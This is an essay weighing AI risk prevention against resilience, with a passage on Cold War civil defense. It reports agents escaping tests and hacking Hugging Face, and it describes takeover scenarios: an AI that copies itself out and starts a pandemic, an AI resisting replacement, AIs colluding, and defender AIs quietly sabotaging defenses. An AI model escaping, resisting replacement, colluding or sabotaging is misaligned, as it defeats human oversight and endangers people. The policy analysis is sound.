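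The precedent shows that a powerful tool for attackers can make software safer if defenders have it too, though the change may still be painful. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they concede that government action might have reduced the harm.

AI may also help attackers in ways that fuzzers did not. A fuzzer finds a crash, but a skilled person usually has to turn it into a working attack. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, do this second step. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. For six Firefox releases, GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had already found and repaired these flaws,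 and the repairs showed the attacker where to look, so getting updates to users faster would solve this problem but better bug-finding tools would not.

The other precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a backdoor that would let officials read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions back, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as a warning that a government can badly underestimate what it loses by restricting a technology.

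The restrictions also weakened security. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak encryption that the old export rules had allowed.

But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, while the fear about AI is that a model could break into a hospital's network or help someone design a pathogen. A frontier AI model is also much harder to reproduce than an algorithm short enough to print on a T-shirt. Only a few organizations can train one, so before release it is easier to restrict than encryption was. After an open-weight release, the two cases are much more alike.

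Kapoor and Narayanan mention two other cases that complicate the history. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that, in its first draft, would have banned posting any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime, which shifted the burden toward wrongdoers. After terrorists began using dynamite, Americans accepted more government surveillance. These cases show that societies have sometimes accepted new restrictions and sometimes regretted them, so each proposal needs its own defense.

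### How much time restrictions can buy

Outsiders can check the claim that nonproliferation gains only months by measuring how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average overall lag since January at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives a more recent figure. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on November 4, matched a closed model that had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

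In cybersecurity the lag is somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking tasks and simulated company networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reported a similar figure using a newer model. AISI's December results, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggest that the gap has broadly held. They also show an open-weight model matching Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks.

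These figures depend on which tests are used. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The figures also reflect present policies, and stricter ones might lengthen the lag. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan look roughly right about the current gap. Some in the security field agree. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organizations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could keep such capabilities from malicious users.

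A few months can be very valuable to software maintainers. The flaw is already in the code, so they can look for it before any attack, and every user can download the same repair at almost no cost. A company that needs 45 days to write a repair and get it to its users could do this four times in six months. This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider important but insufficient.

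Scientists usually need to know the pathogen before they can design a vaccine, and then they have to test it in people, manufacture it and get it to patients. The first widely tested COVID-19 vaccines won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, far faster than any earlier vaccine, but their developers had existing research and factories to build on. A country that lacks factories and trained staff needs years to acquire them.

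Suppose, for illustration, that a country needs three years to build enough vaccine capacity, and that in two years a closed model will be able to help someone start a pandemic. If open-weight models can do the same six months later, the country has 30 months for a job that takes 36. The lag between closed and open models is too short to make up the difference, though starting a year earlier would give the country enough time. This is a reason to start building resilience now, but it also means that resilience may not be ready when a country needs it. A restriction that lasted for years would therefore help much more in biology than one that lasted for months.

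### Slow hospitals and dangerous pathogens

Many defenders can't make good use of even six months. A hospital may depend on old medical equipment that staff can't take offline to update, or that the manufacturer no longer supports. Attackers can use open-weight models that have few safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

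Kapoor and Narayanan agree that hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in such places, and to extend bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, beyond technology companies' products. They could also reply that a six-month restriction won't protect a hospital that needs two years to replace its equipment, so slow patching is an argument for restrictions only if the restrictions can last long enough.

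Events in 2026 partly tested the case for resilience. In October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert revisited a claim from a few weeks earlier, that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. GLM-5.3, which he judged about as capable, had by then been available for more than a month with little visible harm. Then came "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" understated the trouble for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He thought reports of overworked security teams showed the system working, and distinguished that strain from a failure of public infrastructure.

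The spread of a powerful hacking model did not bring immediate disaster, which modestly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience. But disclosing a flaw does not fix it, and this test provides no evidence about biological risks.

In biology, attackers may have the advantage, as a study cited by Bengio and colleagues concludes. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a bioterrorist needs not only information but also materials, equipment, and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Society can intervene at those steps by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. It can also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in its defenses. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

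This is a strong reply, partly because biology has the physical bottleneck that AI lacks. But most of these measures, like DNA screening, are also prevention, so in biology Kapoor and Narayanan are largely proposing to restrict access to materials instead of models. Restricting materials may well be better, but if it fails, society will still need vaccines and hospital capacity, which take years to build.

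In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a compromise in which developers publish a model's weights only after showing that its risks are manageable, while governments invest in preparedness. This would leave most open-weight models available. But, as they acknowledge, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Loss of control, and governments that neglect resilience

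The Knight essay answers Thompson's worries about cyberattacks and biology much more fully than the worry about self-improving AI. Bug bounties and DNA screening are defenses against people and would do less against an AI system that no longer followed anyone's instructions. Such a loss of control might be impossible to recover from.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss that danger in *AI as Normal Technology*. They say the most speculative risk they consider is catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system disastrously pursues goals its makers did not intend. They expect organizations to require a system to work reliably on less important tasks before trusting it with critical ones, and they expect people to keep control through ordinary engineering methods such as monitoring and fail-safes. The agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic challenge this view because they did harm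 before anyone had decided to trust them. Those incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, and better containment might have prevented them. But containment is a restriction on AI developers, so on this point the debate is about which restrictions to have rather than whether resilience can replace them.

A more practical objection is that governments have not built much resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way the US government works more than reluctance among voters. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments to act on warnings. Years of added procedures and veto points have made this very difficult. The president can restrict AI companies with just an order, and doing so is morally satisfying because the cost falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

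The explanation is plausible, but it also weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's case. If the government is too hobbled to build resilience, making resilience the main defense may be unwise. They answer that the country will need a competent government for every future technology, and that the alternative is to rely on restrictions they expect to fail. That is a good reason to improve the government, but a treasury deciding what to do this year may still prefer a restriction it can impose.

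### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Governments that have not responded to appeals to safety might still invest in resilience out of self-interest. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience can help a country compete. Jackson compares AI development to a sprint to build advanced AI, followed by a marathon in which countries accumulate its benefits over many years, minus the damage from accidents and misuse. A country that finishes second in the sprint could win the marathon if it suffers less damage.

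In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up starts later but suffers 5% less damage. How much this helps depends on how large the damage is. The table below applies that 5% to invented numbers, in which each country gains 100 a year from AI and the winner of the sprint starts five years earlier.

| Winner's yearly damage | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Time for the runner-up to catch up after starting |
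|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 100 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 11 years |
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | 2 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Already ahead |

A small advantage in resilience is therefore decisive only if AI does nearly as much harm as good, or more harm than good. Jackson recognizes this and treats resilience as a hedge against futures in which accidents are frequent and severe. If AI turns out to be mostly beneficial, coming first matters more than a small advantage in resilience.

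Jackson's argument could make countries either more or less willing to slow down. A government that believes it can prosper from second place has less reason to cut corners to finish first. It can learn from the leader's mistakes and avoid paying for the most expensive research. But for a government near the front, resilience removes a reason to wait. If it expects a new system to bring benefits of 100 and damage of 110, and considers only those two things, it will hold back, but it will go ahead if resilience cuts the damage to 95. Jackson accepts this effect and lists among the advantages of resilience that it would "support national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability".

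Going ahead may be sensible if the figures include all the damage, but Jackson's exclude the most extreme scenarios, such as human extinction, to concentrate on accidents that countries can survive. Jackson says this is not an argument against prevention, and for survivable accidents, resilience and prevention are easy to combine. But a government that used the same calculation to decide how fast to build advanced AI would leave out the main reason for slowing down. Coming second would also no longer be reassuring if Thompson is right to worry that the first country to build self-improving AI would gain an advantage no one else could overcome.

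## The case for putting prevention first

People who put prevention first claim that governments would do more good by spending money and political effort on stopping companies from building dangerous AI systems than by spending them on resilience, even if resilience has some value. Their main reason is that no defense would hold against an AI far more intelligent than the people who designed the defense. Some also object that preparing for harm moves costs from AI companies to the public, or that it treats the arrival of dangerous systems as settled.

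### An opponent that outthinks the defenders

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the main argument for putting prevention first in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky cofounded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. They conclude that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI that would exceed every human at almost every mental task. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasoning before disputing parts of it.

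Engineers build a large AI model by running an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will behave in a new situation. Training a model to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess program pursues a win, and those goals may not be the ones its makers intended. Similarly, evolution favored people who survived and had children, but it produced people who crave ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have equally unplanned goals and little reason to keep humans alive.

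They think such an AI would win any conflict with humanity because it could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes, and invent weapons from science nobody yet understands. They compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. An officer in 1825 could have asked for more horses or thicker walls, but he would not have known to ask for a defense against aircraft.

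The book illustrates this with a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence and builds microscopic factories that copy themselves. A country with good hospitals and full warehouses might survive the pandemic, but not the superintelligence that follows.

Resilience also depends on learning from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second chance. They argue that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one strong enough to kill everyone. They compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth.

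### What the argument assumes

Resilience is nearly useless under this argument only if AI capabilities grow quickly, the resulting AI has hostile or indifferent aims, and defenders have no comparable AI of their own.

MIRI thinks AI of human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. If progress were slower, society would face dangerous but weaker systems first and could improve its defenses after each incident. Kraus points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they expect such a sharp divide between AIs that people can safely study and AIs that could destroy humanity.

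The book's story is also a poor guide to what happens before that break. When Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no government has meaningful AI rules. Kraus considers these assumptions unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable. A society that reacts could still act too late, but it would have some chance to strengthen its defenses before the break.

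On aims, Kraus objects that AI companies, unlike evolution, have engineers who can pause the process, run tests and make changes, and that these companies have to sell useful products and obey the law. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can see a problem and still be unable to fix it.

They have a related answer to the hope that friendly AIs would protect people. If nobody knows how to steer one advanced AI, nobody knows how to steer the others either, and the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. The premise about defenders depends heavily on the premise about aims, because defenders who own powerful AI may still be unable to trust it.

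Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs could defeat humanity without superintelligence. AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and could win if they coordinated. The danger then depends less on sudden leaps in ability, but the case against resilience is also weaker, because people can design defenses against opponents of human ability and limit how much of the economy AIs run.

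### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people can change the balance between attack and defense. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for defensive acceleration, in which inventors speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters and secure software, without handing more power to a central authority.

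Buterin found one criticism of defensive acceleration especially compelling. It holds that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may be no time to build the defenses, so governments must also slow the danger down. In response, he proposed legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. His version of defensive acceleration thus includes a large prevention measure to give defenders time.

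Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) applies the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 quietly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. Yet the scenario also has medicine curing cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors and air filters in buildings.

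He roughly estimates that, for an airborne disease, cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18. If the disease were as contagious as measles, each case might otherwise infect 15 people. With these measures, each case would infect fewer than one person on average, and the disease would die out.

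The multiplication assumes the measures work independently, but an intelligent attacker would look for a pathogen that defeats several at once. A disease in which each case infects 30 others would also keep spreading, because each case would still infect about 1.7 people (30 divided by 18). Buterin thinks a good chance of even partial failure could deter an AI already in a powerful position from attacking, though he doesn't promise humans a clean victory.

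He also names three conditions that defenders need. Consensus-1 must not control all the world's police and physical security, must not be able to hack every country's defenses at once, and must not persuade people that defense is unnecessary. He is more optimistic than most security experts about hacking, because developers with equally good tools could find flaws before releasing their software. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI assistants that are loyal to them.

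Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, argues that in the scenario nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The second-strongest AI is misaligned too, or its makers have merged with the leader. An untrustworthy AI could also fund impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it.

Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario's sudden strike, and that longer timelines leave more room for defenses. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the rapid phase and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. But he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Raschka's December figure of a 93-day lag for the best open-weight model is close to that limit, but the model is Chinese and the figure reflects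 today's pace of progress. A three-month lag would matter much more if AI were rapidly improving itself.

Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thinks six months could be acceptable, because building the physical means for a takeover would take years. He also suggests testing for sabotage by having human experts list the best defenses themselves and compare their list with the AI's. Kokotajlo doubts that a company's staff could agree on what a suspicious omission meant.

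Yudkowsky asks in the same discussion why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots encourage. If companies don't build simple defenses in advance, he sees little reason to expect them to build elaborate ones. He is right to warn against assuming that defenses will be built because they are possible, but the same doubt applies to a worldwide ban, which would need governments to act together before a disaster.

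Buterin's reply is therefore strongest against the premise that defenders have no comparable AI. It gets stronger the longer AI takes to become superintelligent. He deliberately leaves aside whether a superintelligence would have dangerous aims. If those aims are very hard to control, Kokotajlo's answer mostly stands.

### Incidents that people could manage

Gruetzemacher argues that very little research covers how to manage a loss of control because people assume that nobody could manage one, and cites Yudkowsky and Soares as an example. Their book came out in 2025, so it can't explain decades of neglect, and Gruetzemacher also lists several response plans from 2025 and 2026. Still, if researchers treat every loss of control as hopeless, they will neglect the ones that people could manage.

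Some incidents would not involve a hostile AI. Groups of AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people could step in, and accidentally drain a vital system. Automatic cutoffs could stop this, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash, because the agents wouldn't be trying to get around them. Other incidents might involve an AI that is hostile but still weak. An AI that had just escaped would depend for a while on computers that people could find and switch off. An AI that expected its makers to replace it might attempt a takeover that would probably fail.

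Gruetzemacher answers that defenders don't have to outsmart a true superintelligence if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits. An AI can't remotely close a disconnected switch, and it may be unable to break well-designed cryptography. It would then have to try riskier methods, such as persuading the people who hold the keys. This challenges the idea that greater intelligence defeats every defense. But the proposal needs an exhaustive list of the ways an AI could make recovery impossible, and Gruetzemacher doesn't know which organization could produce one. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence to find a way that isn't on the list.

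Even if they are right about superintelligence, their argument has little bearing on these lesser incidents. The case for preparing for such incidents still holds unless preparing makes the worst outcome more likely.

### Who carries the burden

Another objection is that the public ends up paying for protection against risks that AI companies create. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) make a similar complaint about chatbots in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*. OpenAI tells ChatGPT's users to check important information, and the companion app Replika warns that its AI isn't equipped to give advice. Maitra et al. see such warnings as a way to make users responsible for faults in the product. They are writing about individual users, but the concern extends naturally to public spending on resilience, such as vaccine stockpiles.

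They argue that it is often morally unjustified to hold users responsible for harms that come from a company's design. They also make the practical argument that talk of individual responsibility crowds out talk of regulation, because public attention is limited. They support this with research on climate change, where the two framings have often been mutually exclusive.

Economists would add a claim about incentives, which can support a different conclusion than fairness does. Suppose a new model will cause the public an expected loss of 20, and its developer could prevent all of it with a precaution that costs 8. If the public instead spent 5 on resilience, the loss would fall to 6, for a total cost of 11, so the precaution is cheaper for society.

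A developer that never pays for the harm will skip the precaution whether or not the public prepares. Resilience may be unfair in that case, but it doesn't make the developer any less careful. A developer that must pay for the harm will take the precaution if the public hasn't prepared, because the precaution costs 8 and the harm costs 20. Once the public has prepared, the harm costs only 6, so the developer will skip the precaution even though it pays for all the remaining damage. If the developer also has to pay for the resilience, its bill without the precaution rises to 11, and the precaution is worth taking again.

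The burden-shifting argument is mainly a reason to charge AI companies for resilience, not to leave the public unprepared. It supports putting prevention first only if governments can't make the companies pay, or if public spending on resilience takes attention away from regulation.

Buterin suggests holding the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe liable, which is close to what the critics oppose. He would also hold users, and perhaps AI companies, liable. Under this proposal, a power company might have to pay if an AI hacked its computers. That looks unfair if the AI's developer was careless, but the power company is the one that can secure its own computers. Because it can't stop the developer from releasing a dangerous model, this liability would strengthen resilience more than prevention.

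### A ban on superintelligence

Preparing for a dangerous technology can also make its arrival seem inevitable, and some arguments for resilience reinforce that impression. Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because it is politically easier than slowing AI development. The broadcaster Timandra Harkness, in UnHerd (2026), goes further and calls attempts to prevent increasingly autonomous AI "futile". She wants governments to make infrastructure sturdier instead, and notes that a fire at a single electricity substation shut down Heathrow Airport.

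Harkness was responding to the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament in September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would ban the development of superintelligence in the UK, restrict work leading toward it, and require the government to seek a global ban. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support this one.

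ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* shows how far a prevention-first policy could go. The bill would make it a crime to intentionally or recklessly develop a superintelligence, to deploy or operate one, or to deliberately automate AI research. Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies on its own. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and report their capacity to the government. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

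Under the draft, containment is no substitute for prevention. A court deciding whether a developer had been reckless would disregard extra precautions meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence instead of preventing its development. For example, a well-guarded data center would not excuse the project.

Yet the draft's definition of superintelligence depends partly on resilience. It covers an AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. If those institutions became much harder to hack or deceive, an AI that once met the definition might no longer meet it. Better defenses could therefore narrow the ban and allow companies to build more capable systems. Supporters of resilience might call that progress, but it might be what supporters of the ban fear.

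In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, the MP Sobel supports both a ban and a government power to shut down dangerous AI, calling the shutdown power necessary but limited. Sobel cites OpenAI's disclosure that its systems had escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A shutdown power could help in another incident like that, and people can support it without accepting superintelligence.

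A British ban also wouldn't stop a company abroad. Sobel admits that the bill may not lead to an international agreement by itself. A similar American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would set prison terms of up to 20 years and make a worldwide ban US policy, according to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. Until the main AI powers agree, a country that has banned superintelligence still needs some protection from AI built elsewhere.

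### How much of the harm must be unrecoverable

Prevention should come first if it reduces expected loss more than resilience does for the same money. In the earlier example with two catastrophes, the recoverable one contributed 4 to expected loss and the unrecoverable one contributed 10, or about 71% of the total. Resilience that cut the recoverable loss by 40% reduced expected loss by 1.6, while prevention that cut both probabilities by a tenth reduced it by 1.4, so resilience is slightly better if the two cost the same.

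Prevention saves more than resilience once the unrecoverable share of expected loss passes 75%. At that share, the unrecoverable catastrophe contributes 12 of a total expected loss of 16, so each measure saves 1.6. In general, if prevention cuts both probabilities by a fraction c and resilience cuts the recoverable loss by a fraction r, prevention saves more when the unrecoverable share is greater than 1 − c/r. The table keeps r at 40% and shows how this threshold changes with c.

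| Effect of the prevention measure | Unrecoverable share of expected loss above which prevention comes first |
|---|---|
| Cuts both probabilities by 5% | 87.5% |
| Cuts both probabilities by 10% | 75% |
| Cuts both probabilities by 20% | 50% |
| Cuts only the unrecoverable probability by 10% | 80% |

The last row resembles a ban on superintelligence that does nothing to prevent ordinary cyberattacks or bioterrorism. Such a policy needs a higher share because it does nothing about recoverable disasters.

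These are shares of expected loss, not of the number of catastrophes. If an unrecoverable catastrophe is ten times as bad as a recoverable one, the 75% threshold is reached when about 23% of catastrophes are unrecoverable. If it is a hundred times as bad, about 3% is enough. Someone who gives great weight to future generations can therefore put prevention first while expecting nearly all AI catastrophes to be recoverable.

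Yudkowsky's estimate is well above any of these thresholds. According to Kraus, he once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects the view that everything depends on whether people solve alignment, which leaves more room for outcomes between safety and permanent disempowerment. But some of those outcomes could also be permanent, so rejecting that view isn't enough to justify putting resilience first.

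All these thresholds assume that resilience does nothing about unrecoverable catastrophes. If it instead made more than about 11% of them recoverable, then with the losses in the example it would beat a measure that cut the probabilities of both kinds of catastrophe by a tenth, whatever share of catastrophes were unrecoverable. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the percentage made recoverable near zero for a superintelligence. Buterin and Gruetzemacher expect defenses to do better, but neither has measured how often defenses would work.

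## What Cold War civil defense cost and why American shelter programs failed

Nobody has yet had to defend a society against an AI catastrophe, but the United States spent more than forty years preparing for another disaster that it was also trying to prevent. Civil defense, which meant protecting civilians from attack through shelters, evacuation, warning and stockpiles, was the resilience side of American nuclear policy. Prevention relied mainly on deterrence, the threat to answer any attack with unacceptable damage. Civil defense never received enough money to show whether a large shelter program would have strengthened or weakened deterrence. Its record is better evidence about the politics of funding resilience, since officials repeatedly concluded that shelters would save tens of millions of lives, and Congress or the president repeatedly declined to pay for them.

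### The first requests and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and North Korea invaded the South the following June. In that atmosphere, Congress passed the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, which left most of the work to states and cities. The new Federal Civil Defense Administration could draw up plans, train people, and pay half the cost of states' supplies and equipment.

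The agency first asked for $403 million, including $250 million to locate, improve and build shelters in likely target cities. Congress approved $31.75 million. *American Civil Defense 1945–1984* (Blanchard, 1985) reports that the sense of crisis had faded by the time the request arrived, because the Korean front had begun to stabilize. Key members of the House also thought states and citizens should be responsible for "expensive things" such as shelters.

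Blanchard worked on civil defense for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and believed in shelters, but criticizes the officials who asked for them. They couldn't tell Congress what the $250 million would buy or how many lives it would save, and one explained the figure as a good first start on a massive job. Millard Caldwell, who directed the civil defense agency at the time, said that a comprehensive system would cost $300 billion. His estimate was off the cuff and the agency had no plans to build such a system, but opponents used the figure for years to argue that spending a few million was pointless. The agency then asked for the same $250 million in each of the next two years. Under President Truman, Congress provided about a tenth of what the administration requested.

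Meanwhile, the blast and heat of the first hydrogen bombs convinced Caldwell's successor, Val Peterson, that cities were doomed, so he replaced shelters with plans to evacuate. In March 1954 an American test called Bravo showed that a hydrogen bomb exploded near the ground could spread deadly fallout, or radioactive dust, over thousands of square miles, so people who had fled a city might die in the open. One plan called for trenches along the highways, which evacuees would cover with tarpaper when the attack came. Evacuation also depended on the several hours' warning that bombers would give, which missiles would cut to minutes.

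Fallout made a cheaper kind of shelter useful. A blast shelter has to withstand the explosion, and people must be inside before it happens. A fallout shelter only has to put enough heavy material between its occupants and the dust, and people outside the blast zone may have an hour or more to reach it. Radiation falls about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time, so it drops to about a tenth of its initial strength after 7 hours, a hundredth after two days, and a thousandth after two weeks. People in the worst areas would therefore have to stay inside for about two weeks.

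### The Gaither Report and Eisenhower's refusal

By 1957 the civil defense agency had returned to the idea of shelters and proposed a $32 billion system. President Eisenhower asked a panel of scientists and executives to study the proposal. The panel's report, known as the Gaither Report after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, reached the president in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

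Congress later published the declassified text in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976). The panel recommended fallout shelters for the whole population and said it knew of no other defense likely to save more lives for the money. The shelters would cost about $25 billion, or about two-thirds of the annual defense budget, then $38 billion. War Room, a journal of the US Army War College, equates $25 billion then with $229 billion in 2020 dollars.

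In its estimate, the panel assumed that the Soviet Union would explode 2,500 megatons (the force of 2.5 billion tons of TNT) on both cities and military targets. Without protection, about half the population would be killed or injured. Fallout shelters would spare nearly half of those people. Adding blast shelters might cut casualties to 10% of the population, but would cost another $20 to $30 billion. The panel wanted more research before anyone built them.

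The estimate would not hold for long. The panel thought a fallout program might take five years to complete. It also expected that from the early 1970s each side would have enough accurate missiles to kill almost everyone in the other's cities, even those in blast shelters. Shelters might still save many people in the countryside, but the panel was asking Eisenhower to spend a great deal on protection that could lose much of its value within about a decade of completion.

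The panel gave the highest value to protecting American bombers from surprise attack and adding missiles, which would cost $19 billion over five years. It put shelters in a second group, along with defenses against aircraft and missiles. That group would also cost $25 billion over five years, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records how the council, the president's main forum for defense policy, debated the shelters in January 1958. Leo Hoegh, who now ran civil defense, compared the cost of $125 per person to a year's car insurance. Budget officials showed that the government could pay for the panel's highest-value measures over five years and still have a surplus, but that adding shelters would create a $19 billion deficit. The secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, doubted that city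 dwellers, who paid most of the taxes, would fund shelters that could not protect cities. Voters in his hometown had just rejected a bond issue for a modest civil defense program.

Vice President Richard Nixon made a more basic objection. Even if shelters reduced the deaths from an attack from 60 million to 40 million, he said, the United States would be finished. Eisenhower agreed that there was no use in talking about recovery after 100 million casualties. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, disagreed. He wanted deterrence to come first, but thought that if it failed, the important question would be whether the country could survive and rebuild.

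Nixon's argument makes sense only if a society has a fairly sharp breaking point and the attack would push it past that point with or without shelters. Nobody at the meeting knew where the breaking point was, and Eisenhower asked for a study of how severe a disaster would be manageable. Supporters and critics of AI resilience have much the same disagreement about whether a loss of control would push society past its breaking point regardless of preparation.

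The council decided against a nationwide program. It chose to put "predominant emphasis" on retaliatory forces and on defenses against incoming weapons, but it accepted fallout shelters in principle and asked for research on them. According to the State Department record, cost was "only one, but not the determining, element". Raymond Saulnier, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, had told the meeting that the economy could bear the expense. Eisenhower's wish for balanced budgets surely mattered too, but the members raised enough other objections that they might well have rejected a cheaper program.

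### Kennedy's program

President Kennedy made a narrower case for civil defense in May 1961, telling Congress that it could not deter an attack or guarantee protection from blast. He argued that deterrence relied on leaders acting rationally, and that civil defense was "insurance" against a war that started through miscalculation or accident. On July 25, during the Berlin crisis, he told Americans on television that families outside the range of blast and fire could be saved if they had shelter. He asked for $207.6 million, and Congress approved all of it, the first time since the Second World War that it had met a civil defense request in full.

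The speech also set off a rush to build private shelters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014) describes forty manufacturers selling them, some for more than $4,000. The boom led to an ugly argument over whether families should share their shelters. One man in a Chicago suburb planned to mount a machine gun at the hatch to keep the neighbors out. Kennedy regretted raising the issue. By one estimate, there were about 200,000 home shelters in 1965, or one for every 266 households.

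The government then concentrated on public shelters, mostly in existing buildings. Engineers surveyed basements, tunnels and the inner rooms of tall buildings, asked the owners for permission, put up signs and delivered supplies. In a booklet on its shelter program, the Department of Defense (1963) reported that engineers had found suitable space for 104 million people and marked shelters for 54 million. Shelters for 26 million had at least some supplies. The supplies, including food, water containers and medical kits, cost $2.42 per person. Each person would get 10,000 calories of biscuits and a carbohydrate supplement and 14 quarts of water, or about 700 calories and one quart a day for two weeks.

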